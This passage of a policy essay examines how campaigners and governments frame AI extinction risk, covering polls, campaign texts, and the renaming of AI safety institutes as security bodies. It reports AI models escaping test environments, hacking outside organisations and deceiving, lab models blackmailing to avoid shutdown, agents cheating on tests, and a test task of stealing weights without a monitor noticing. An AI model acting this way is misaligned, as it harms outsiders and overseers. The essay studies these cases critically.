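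Trippenbach and colleagues think the extinction framing did poorly partly because people are reluctant to think about death, though they admit they have no direct evidence of this for AI. Later evidence better fits another of their explanations, that the danger seems remote from anything people have experienced. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to record their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Liberals found these fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

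Between the rounds, the full story of the attack on Hugging Face came out. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Catastrophes that had sounded like scaremongering in the first round now seemed plausible. The new script also differed in other ways, including an open admission that the subject sounded like science fiction. Because of these changes, and because the researchers did not assign people to scripts at random, the comparison does not measure the effect of the incident. It does suggest that extinction messages might do better now than in October 2025, when advocates had no such incident to describe.

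Engagious found that the best order was to start with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, move to the Hugging Face attack, and only then discuss future catastrophes and possible laws. First-round participants already supported the six proposed policies, which included government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they feared catastrophe.

### Support for policies, and votes

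Voters strongly favour keeping AI under control when pollsters raise the subject. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely American voters, in which 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, 84% agreed that Congress should ensure that the risk of losing control is addressed, and 82% opposed building AI smarter than humans until companies can show that they can control it. Respondents agreed or disagreed with these statements without seeing an opposing argument. When the institute made voters choose between two approaches to regulation, support for the stricter one was lower but still ranged from 62% to 78%.

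Arguments against regulation can also be persuasive. In a 2025 survey of 1,202 adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, majorities of 59–69% said the arguments against testing AI that makes life-changing decisions were convincing. But they were even more wary of leaving AI unconstrained.

The AI Policy Institute's poll gives little evidence that national security is the most popular way to present safety testing. Mandatory safety testing before release had 72% support among both Democrats and Republicans, while "national-security testing" of the most capable models had 65% among Republicans and 56% among Democrats. The two proposals also differed in other ways, and the institute did not design them as a controlled comparison. Republicans favoured export controls more than Democrats did, by 72% to 61%.

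Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, came closer to measuring votes. They surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against federal laws that would stop states regulating AI. They told respondents that the Democratic or Republican candidate in their district had taken one of three positions, with party and position chosen at random, and asked whether this made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Supporting liability for AI companies over harm to children helped candidates with both Trump and Harris voters. Republicans nationally were roughly neutral on limiting states' power to regulate AI, but it was unpopular with Republicans in several of the states the survey examined closely.

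The same survey asked when AI companies should face major fines. About 70% supported them if a chatbot persuades a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69% if a rogue AI shuts down a power plant. So a danger from AI acting on its own can attract as much support for penalties as a danger to children, at least when it is a specific event with a company to blame and not a risk to the whole species.

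The jobs framing did best in a test aimed at winning elections. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026) combines in-survey experiments on more than 1,000 videos from January 2025 to March 2026. Videos with a populist message about AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on any other topic. The example script promised new jobs, healthcare and housing to people whose work AI had taken, paid for by corporations and billionaires. Nothing in the script would make an AI system safer, so its success is weak evidence of whether voters would reward a politician for preventing a catastrophe.

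The script also said that AI was projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objected that this figure had no credible empirical basis. A more modest claim might have moved fewer voters.

AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance in Blue Rose Research's polling, even after a rapid rise, so voters can overwhelmingly support an off switch and still choose their candidates for other reasons. Toscano and Stone warned against taking people's stated voting intentions too literally, and none of the three positions they tested was about preventing an AI catastrophe.

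## How do campaigners now argue that AI is dangerous?

Campaigners were leaving future generations out of their public texts before researchers ran most of those tests. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction is 22 words long, gives no date and proposes no policy. Both longtermists and people who cared only about their own children could sign it. The organisers kept it short deliberately, writing in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks and that a succinct statement might help, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, urged governments to confront the threat to human existence while also dealing with immediate problems such as misinformation.

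Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) were much blunter. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to keep very capable AI under control, and Nate Soares is its president. The host of a Carnegie Endowment podcast, introducing Soares, summed up their demand as a binding international freeze on most advanced AI research. The book's website also asks readers to pledge to march in Washington for a treaty, and the organisers will hold the march only if 100,000 people sign up (*Conditional Kickstarter for the “Don’t Build It” March*).

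In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, released a statement on superintelligence. It demands a ban on developing AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in". The statement names no harms, but the institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists several. It starts with lost jobs, continues with lost freedoms, dignity and control, and ends with "even the possibility of human extinction", which was the whole subject in 2023. More than 50,000 people had signed the statement by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

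PauseAI, a network of volunteers, wants an international treaty to pause the largest general-purpose AI systems, and ControlAI, another campaign group, wants to prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI's *What is AI Extinction Risk?* mentions future generations only in saying that, before ChatGPT, most experts thought superintelligence was "a distant problem for future generations". It says many experts now expect superintelligence within a few years.

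The 2026 campaigns cover much more than extinction. In March, a coalition organised by the Future of Life Institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles on subjects from chatbots that exploit children to a ban on superintelligence. In August, PauseAI and the campaign group WeMove Europe petitioned the European Union with *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026). Irreplaceable, a new American group, called a walkout for 20 October, and its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations.

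| Text | Future generations | Who suffers | How soon | Demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety statement, 2023 | Not mentioned | Humanity | No date | Make the risk a global priority |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Not in the central claim | Everyone on Earth | Whenever someone builds superintelligence | International treaty to stop research |
| Statement on superintelligence, 2025 | Not mentioned | Workers, citizens, perhaps everyone (Hardin's list) | Under ten years (Hardin's figure) | Ban until it is safe and the public agrees |
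| PauseAI's published aims | Only "our future" | Everyone | Months or decades | Pause by treaty |
| ControlAI's published aims | Mentioned as a view now out of date | Everyone | A few years | Ban on superintelligence |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, 2026 | Only "humanity's future options" | Children, families, workers, citizens | Partly now | 33 principles, including a ban |
| WeMove Europe petition, 2026 | Not mentioned | People's livelihoods, data and safety | Now | Temporary pause, proof of safety, liability |
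| Irreplaceable walkout, 2026 | Not in the main appeal | Workers, neighbourhoods, everyone | Now | Freeze AI |

The declaration's clause against "societal lock-in" comes closest to longtermism in the table. Under it, AI must not "irreversibly limit our agency over our future", which is similar to the second half of the definition of existential risk. Concern for future generations also still appears as concern for family. At the declaration's launch, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies spoke of a brighter future for "every generation to come" (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*).

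### The arguments that recur

Campaigners who argue that AI may kill you and your family now rely heavily on testimony from the people who build it. On 8 September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests whether the company's alignment methods work, wrote that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. Irreplaceable quoted him on its campaign page, and by 17 September protesters had taken the figure to Downing Street, according to IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). Such testimony is persuasive because it goes against the speaker's commercial interest, but it is still one person's judgement.

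PauseAI instead uses a survey average. In its *FAQ*, it asks whether you would board a plane if its engineers thought it had a 14% chance of crashing, which is the average chance AI researchers gave of a very bad outcome. The median in the same survey was 5%, so a minority of very worried researchers pulls up the average. Few people would board at 5% either, so the choice of figure matters less than it might seem.

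The plane comparison also introduces the complaint that companies are gambling with people's lives without their consent. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether it was OK. The superintelligence statement makes public support a separate condition, so even a system that scientists agreed was safe would remain banned until the public wanted it. The argument from consent helps campaigners because people don't have to agree on how likely disaster is to object to strangers imposing even modest risks on them. It also focuses on people alive today, since nobody can ask the unborn. But we accept some risks from cars and factories that we never individually agreed to, because public bodies set the limits. The complaint is therefore a much better argument for regulation than for a permanent ban.

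Others argue that AI is already doing harm. Aguirre said at the declaration's launch that AI companies had "harmed children and ruined lives", and WeMove Europe told its supporters that AI had helped to put innocent people in handcuffs. The groups also lead with jobs and children, the themes that did best in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test. PauseAI's *AI is not just coming for your job* begins with lawyers, designers and drivers and reaches human extinction only after discussing who gets a loan, a diagnosis or bail. It argues that these threats share a cause, because the same companies are racing to outperform humans at everything and admit that they don't know how to control the result.

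That connection is reasonable, but the demand for a pause fits the extinction argument better than the jobs argument. PauseAI would let companies resume once they had proved to independent evaluators that their systems were safe, but a perfectly safe system could still take every job on the list. A pause would also leave existing systems in place, and they can already take some of those jobs.

### One forecast in two wordings

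An advocate could use Hubinger's forecast in either of these ways:

- **Longtermist:** "There is a one-in-ten chance that AI will end human history this decade. A hundred trillion people might otherwise live after us, so we stand to lose ten trillion lives on average."
- **Present-generation:** "There is a one-in-ten chance that AI will kill you, your children and everyone you know within ten years. Nobody asked you whether to take that risk."

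The longtermist figure uses Greaves and MacAskill's modest estimate of how many people will live in the future. Among the eight billion people now alive, the expected loss is 800 million lives. That is 12,500 times smaller than the longtermist figure, but still far worse than any war in history. Anyone who accepts the forecast has ample reason to support a pause, whichever figure they use.

A much later forecast date would undermine only the present-generation argument. If the forecast probability fell to one in 100,000, a longtermist could still speak of a billion lives lost on average. But someone hearing the present-generation argument would face about a hundredth of an American's risk of dying in a car accident over the same decade, and might reasonably stop listening.

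Someone who hopes that superintelligence will cure the diseases of old age might also think the risk worth taking. Signatories of the superintelligence statement reply that people can have the cures without that risk. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wants rapid work on AI tools that cure diseases, but no autonomous machines smarter than people. It is unclear whether narrower tools would find cures as quickly, and the present-generation case for a long ban depends more on the answer than the longtermist case does.

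Yudkowsky and Soares make both the present-generation and the longtermist argument and see no conflict between them. On their book's website, in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, they write that backing off from superintelligence is the best way both to protect their loved ones and to make the long-term future go well, for non-human minds as well as human ones. They left this discussion out of the book's main text because they did not think the core argument needed it, and observed that most people don't want a rogue machine to kill them or their families.

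### What the break-ins added

Before the summer of 2026, campaigners mostly had to rely on expert opinion and laboratory tests. ControlAI said that AI systems in test scenarios had lied, blackmailed and even tried to kill to avoid being shut down, but conceded that they were not yet powerful or autonomous enough to cause a catastrophe. A sceptic could reply that researchers had designed those scenarios to provoke bad behaviour.

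Campaigners can now point to AI agents that have broken into real organisations. Hugging Face was attacked in July, and news followed that a Meta model had hacked another company. WeMove Europe opened its petition with the Meta story, writing that it was the third time in a few weeks that an AI system had "gone rogue, operating beyond human control". The group presents the break-ins as sufficient reason for a pause and doesn't mention extinction.

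"Gone rogue" only loosely describes what the companies reported. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

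These incidents are good evidence that companies can lose control of the agents they are testing, that the agents are skilled enough to harm outsiders, and that a model may ignore signs that it has gone too far. Campaigners no longer have to ask the public to imagine any of this. But Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a superintelligence will develop goals that conflict with ours, and that it will win. The Claude models in these incidents were carrying out tasks people had given them, and people were able to stop them. We can't tell from the break-ins whether later systems will want to resist, or how soon any system could defeat every human attempt to stop it. Huntington (2026), reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, noted that the book does not address current AI at all.

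People who accept all these facts can still disagree about what to do. Aircraft became safe through decades of learning from failures, so the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, writing before the incidents, proposed a confidential database of AI near-misses in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025). On that view, the break-ins are the kind of small failure that teaches engineers what to fix. Yudkowsky and Soares think this works for most technologies but not for superintelligence, where "we get no second chances". If they are right, fixing each break-in could even be dangerous, since it might give companies the confidence to build something they can't fix.

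Some politicians want to treat dangerous behaviour in weaker systems as a warning. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, two leading progressives, proposed a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

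### Allies who want different things

The old case for AI safety came mainly from philosophers and computer scientists, but recent campaigns have drawn a wider range of supporters. Walter Kim, who leads the National Association of Evangelicals, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the papacy on AI, signed the superintelligence statement. The teachers' and actors' unions and a parents' group, Parents RISE!, backed the 2026 declaration. So did Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (Javaid, 2026) describes a September rally in Washington to press Congress for limits on AI. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a spokesman for the Future of Life Institute called AI "the only issue" on which such people were fighting for the same thing.

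Campaigners have overlapping goals. QOSHE's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025) described how the Alliance for Secure AI, which tries to unite left and right, launched in 2025 with two advertisements carrying different messages for different audiences. When Sanders and Casar published their bill, the Alliance's chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited them with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had told state agencies in March to work with the Future of Life Institute on training crisis counsellors and collecting reports of harm from AI companions, a much narrower measure than a ban on superintelligence. Trump told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme" to control AI.

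The unions and the extinction campaigners can support the same law, but they hold nearly opposite beliefs about what AI will be able to do. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, supported "the spirit" of the declaration in a separate statement. It warned against accepting that AI adoption is inevitable, and stressed that the technology has limits and does not supersede workers' knowledge and experience. Yudkowsky and Soares, by contrast, think that AI will soon have far too few limits.

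The allies also disagree about the future they want to protect. The declaration condemns an "influential fringe" that would alter or replace humanity, and says companies should not design AI systems that deserve legal personhood. Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity should build superintelligence one day, once it understands how, and hope to share the universe with strange new minds. Greaves and MacAskill's larger estimates of the future population include conscious minds running on computers, a future that many of the declaration's supporters would see as a defeat.

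### Does AI safety need ordinary people?

*The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that experts have spent years trying to regulate AI through private conversations with little to show for it, and that industry lobbyists and populist politicians have filled the space they left. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money unless it allies with people who can use their votes, jobs and unions as leverage. McCoy added that extinction talk among rich San Francisco technologists is "not the message that is going to get hundreds of people to show up".

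Protest turnout supports McCoy. A San Francisco protest against the AI race in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Torrez counted about two dozen at a September rally (*'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026). A PauseAI march in London in November drew hundreds, according to Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* (2026). That is progress, but far short of the 100,000 that Yudkowsky and Soares want for their march in Washington.

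John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to the public, says campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination". This means starting with a parent's worries about a data centre near the school or a teenager's chatbot, and presenting extinction as the end point of those fears. Sherman's career also shows how hard it is to control an angrier message. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with him about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack. *Transformer* treats the attack as a reason to organise, since a political movement gives angry people an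 alternative to violence.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks a popular movement would end up dropping the issue of extinction. Demands that draw crowds, such as a halt to data centres, don't necessarily make good policy, and Leicht fears that a badly run movement would waste the field's best assets, its credibility with experts and the public's vague support for regulation. Kasirzadeh, by contrast, argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms engineers can already measure and reduce. In her view, it can persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations and make lawmakers suspect that the risks are science fiction. She thinks work on ordinary harms and work on extinction can help each other if ordinary harms come first, because visible improvements in safety could win lasting support for work on existential risk.

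Campaigning on other grievances alongside extinction can change who joins. In a discussion of *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a PauseAI volunteer guessed that about half of new members cared much less about extinction than about other grievances. The volunteer called the risk of PauseAI becoming simply an anti-AI group "a real one".

The campaigns of 2026 partly confirm Leicht's prediction. PauseAI's joint petition and the Pro-Human declaration both leave out the word "extinction" but keep the demand that would do most to prevent it, a pause in one case and a ban in the other. Where extinction campaigners were not involved, that demand can be missing too. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, for a London march on 5 December 2026, lists surveillance, stolen copyright, misinformation and damage to the environment. It calls for democratic oversight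 and regulation, which a government could introduce while still allowing a company to build a superintelligence.

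## Why do governments discuss AI risk as a security problem?

Campaigners against superintelligence mostly claim to speak for everyone on Earth, but since 2025 the British and American governments have talked more about protecting their own citizens from criminals, terrorists and rival states that use AI. Neither government had relied much on arguments about future generations, so the main change in official language has been from protecting humanity to protecting the nation.

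### From "safety" to "security"

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", which covers both people who misuse AI and systems that escape control. They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but they also wanted action on bias, privacy and human rights. Since many of the risks cross borders, they promised to work on them together. The declaration does not use the phrase "national security" or mention extinction or future generations.

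Britain set up its AI Safety Institute the same month to test advanced AI systems. In the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, hoped to capture AI's benefits "for future generations to come", which faintly resembles longtermist language. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". It planned to test for abilities useful to attackers, harm to society (such as discrimination and loss of privacy), weak safeguards and loss of control. Some of this was security work from the start, because only governments have the secret information needed to judge certain threats.

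Donelan's successor, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would gain a criminal misuse team run with the Home Office and would work with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and ten days later told Parliament, in the statement *AI Security Institute* (UK Parliament, 2025), that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. This was only partly true, because the 2023 list of things to test had included discrimination and biased outputs, which Kyle now left to other programmes in his department.

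Loss of control remained a concern. The press release did not mention it, but Kyle told Parliament that danger might come "from the models themselves". The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* covers systems that act without meaningful human oversight, AI's power to manipulate people, and its effects on society. The institute's researchers built 50 tasks to test whether a system could copy itself across the internet. In one, a model has to steal model weights (the numbers that make up a model) while doing a legitimate job, without a second AI noticing. In April 2026 the institute published an update on whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

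The American institute changed more. In May 2024 its goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and support coordination, including through a global network of such institutes, according to *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* from NIST, the federal standards agency that houses the institute. Its work covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024).

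On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", but it kept national security as the reason for testing. The centre would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess rival countries' AI, look for hidden backdoors in it, resist foreign regulation of American technology and "ensure U.S. dominance of international AI standards". The statement did not list loss of control or individual rights among the centre's tasks.

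The centre soon got a third name. Trump told the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that American documents would now say "Super Intelligence", and a week later he ordered federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). The centre's NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists almost the same tasks as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Trump uses the term to praise existing AI, whereas campaigners use "superintelligence" for a future machine that might end human control.

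| Old name | New name | Took on | Dropped | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Criminal misuse; partnership with defence scientists | Bias as a focus | Loss of control, manipulation, effects on society |
| US AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025) | Rivals' AI; resisting foreign rules; US dominance of standards | Public safety and individual rights as stated concerns | Voluntary testing for threats to national security |
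| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (autumn 2026) | Nothing of substance | The term "AI" | Nearly the whole task list |

The narrowing continued in 2026. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House), which tells officials to write a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government early access. The order does not mention biological weapons or loss of control. Later that month the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI could soon speed up both cyberattacks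 and cyber defence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). China, which had joined the 2023 warning, was not part of this one.

Not all American states have followed Washington. A California law in force since January 2026 defines a "catastrophic risk" as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Possible causes include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction and a model evading its developer's control. The bill from Sanders and Casar to ban superintelligence also treats AI itself as a danger.

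### Why people who fear catastrophe make the security case

Some steps that would protect a country from hackers and terrorists would also help prevent an AI takeover. For example, guarding a model's weights well makes them harder for both foreign spies and a misbehaving AI to copy. Evaluators can measure a model's hacking skill now, but nobody can yet test how a superintelligence would behave. Governments also already have agencies, budgets and legal powers for security, but have never had a ministry for the long-term future.

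Leopold Aschenbrenner made a much more ambitious argument in *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024 after he left OpenAI. He extrapolated trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency and found it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher. Companies could then run millions of copies, which might make a decade of progress in a year or less and produce superintelligence. Its owner would gain a decisive military advantage, perhaps even over countries with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner wanted much stricter security at American AI companies, which were so poorly guarded that Chinese spies could steal their crucial methods. He also wanted more computing power built in the United States. He expected the government to take charge by 2027 or 2028 through something like the Manhattan Project.

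His argument is also about safety, which is why it appealed to people afraid of losing control of AI. He argues that aligning a superintelligence would be hardest during the sudden burst of progress. A country two months ahead of its rival could not pause then without losing its lead, but a country two years ahead could use some of that time to work on alignment. It could also offer rivals a share of the benefits if they agreed not to build their own superintelligence. The argument doesn't depend on claims about future generations, but it does make two political assumptions, that a government would use its lead for caution and that the rival would not respond by speeding up.

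The authors of *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) doubted the second. They were Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI. They argued that China would not sit and watch while the United States built a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, and proposed a form of deterrence instead. It works like this:

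1. A state sees a rival getting close to superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it could dominate everyone else. If it loses control, the system could threaten everyone, including the state that is watching.
2. Either outcome could be a disaster, so the state would rather stop the project than wait to see which happens.
3. It has ways to do so. Spies can find the project, insiders can corrupt the training of a model, and hackers can attack a data centre's power or cooling. As a last resort, the state can bomb it.
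4. These attacks are fairly likely to work, because the data centres for the largest models are big, expensive and hard to hide.
5. Every power knows this, so none expects to win by rushing for sole control. The threat of sabotage holds them all back.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the great powers are already in this situation. To make it less likely to end in war, they recommend that states spell out how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and eventually allow inspections. They also want governments to keep advanced chips and model weights away from terrorists, and to make more chips and drones at home.

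Nuclear deterrence works partly because nobody can miss a nuclear attack, but companies routinely train better models every few months, so a state might strike too early or realise too late that it should have struck. Destroying a building also doesn't destroy the knowledge needed to train the model. The proposal would probably slow a race only if leaders on both sides believed in superintelligence, could watch each other closely and trusted each other to stop at sabotage. It is also hard to test, because successful covert sabotage might look like an ordinary technical failure.

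### What calling AI a security threat allows

Political scientists explain this kind of language with the theory of securitisation, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A leader declares a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a state or a way of life. If the audience accepts this, leaders can take measures that ordinary politics would not permit, such as secrecy, emergency spending or force. The theory is not a test of whether the threat is real. Wæver generally preferred to move problems back into ordinary politics, where people can argue about them openly.

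The theory helps to explain what the AI safety field gained when officials who might have ignored an argument about the year 3000 found room for AI in existing departments. In May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and companies often supplied versions with the safeguards weakened or removed so that testers could see what the models could do. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. A company seems very unlikely to hand over such a model to an institute without security clearances.

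Security language also helped the American institute survive a change of president. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie saw the continuation of the institute's core mission as a sign of bipartisan support. But that support may not depend on the word "security", since the AI Policy Institute's poll found mandatory safety testing at least as popular as "national-security testing" with voters of both parties.

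Trump's administration has declared a threat but imposed almost no exceptional measures on AI companies, and his June order rules out any mandatory licence for new models. The exceptional measure has been secrecy about testing, beginning with the government telling its testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do, according to Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026). The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that it was still not public. The administration later declined to hand over key documents to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

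Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published test could show people which questions get a chatbot to explain nerve agents. The British institute also says it cannot publish all its methods. But voters and foreign governments cannot tell from a classified test whether a model is safe, or whether officials ignored the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI on the basis of "institutional faith". The NIST page does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released after Hsiao's report, so the secrecy may not apply to competitors' products.

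Security agencies also tend to look for an enemy, and loss of control doesn't involve one. An accident inside an American company fits poorly into a list of tasks about adversaries and weapons, although CAISSI's researchers have written about AI agents that cheat on their tests. Security agencies can also overlook harms that are neither military nor criminal. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, objected to the British change for a different reason. Its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) said the government was turning its attention to using advanced AI in defence, where the systems' own vulnerabilities could endanger national security.

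The British institute adopted a security name and took on defence partners but still studies loss of control and manipulation, so these omissions are not inevitable. The American centre's narrower remit seems to come from what Trump's officials wanted from it.

Campaigners against superintelligence are also trying to get AI treated as a security threat to the whole human species. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied earlier attempts like this and found that they often failed when great powers saw the same danger as a matter of national security. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union distrusted the terms, and both countries built bombs.

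### Did longtermists help start a race with China?

Critics of the race accuse longtermists of helping to cause it, and there is some evidence for this. Aschenbrenner worked at the FTX Future Fund until he and other staff resigned in November 2022. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to found a Washington research centre on technology and security. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and later advised President Biden on technology and national security. In 2020 Carrick Flynn, whose run for Congress Bankman-Fried's committee later backed, co-wrote a Brookings Institution paper with Saif Khan. It urged democracies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment so that China would keep depending on them for advanced chips. The United States imposed sweeping controls on chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022.

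Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who helped set up Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese government race to superintelligence, and that American talk of such a race could help create one. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. If superintelligence is powerful enough to decide who rules the world, rivals may go to war to stop it, its makers may lose control of it, and whoever does control it could overthrow their own democracy.

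Defenders of the controls reply that the rivalry would have existed without longtermists. China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American officials had military reasons to restrict chips. They add that a lead gives the United States room to be careful, and that China, with fewer chips, is less likely to overtake a country that slows down. Longtermist funders have also paid for contact with China, including the unofficial talks that Longview supported.

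Whether a government should race depends mostly on how much haste raises the danger and how bad it would be to lose. Suppose it thinks that a rival's lasting dominance would be half as bad as human extinction. If it proceeds carefully, there is a 5% chance that it loses control and everyone dies, and a 40% chance that the rival wins and keeps control of its own system. If it rushes, the chances are 20% and 10%. The expected losses, measured in extinctions, are equal:

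Careful: 0.05 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.25

Rushed: 0.20 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.25

If the rival's dominance is only a tenth as bad as extinction, the losses are 0.09 for care and 0.21 for haste. These figures rest on invented probabilities. Someone who mainly wants the people now alive to survive will probably rate foreign dominance much closer to a tenth as bad as extinction than to half as bad, though some national security officials will not. A longtermist could take either view, because a dictatorship that lasted for millions of years might be nearly as great a loss as extinction.

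Longtermists therefore probably helped to shape the export controls and made talk of a race to superintelligence more respectable, but they did not cause the rivalry. The criticism is strongest against Aschenbrenner's idea that a lead would be used for safety. Nothing in American policy commits the government or the companies to use it that way. Trump's version of the argument leaves out the pause for safety. When he launched a government website, he said, "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins," and added that there would probably be no second place.

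### Has the security argument produced safety or speed?

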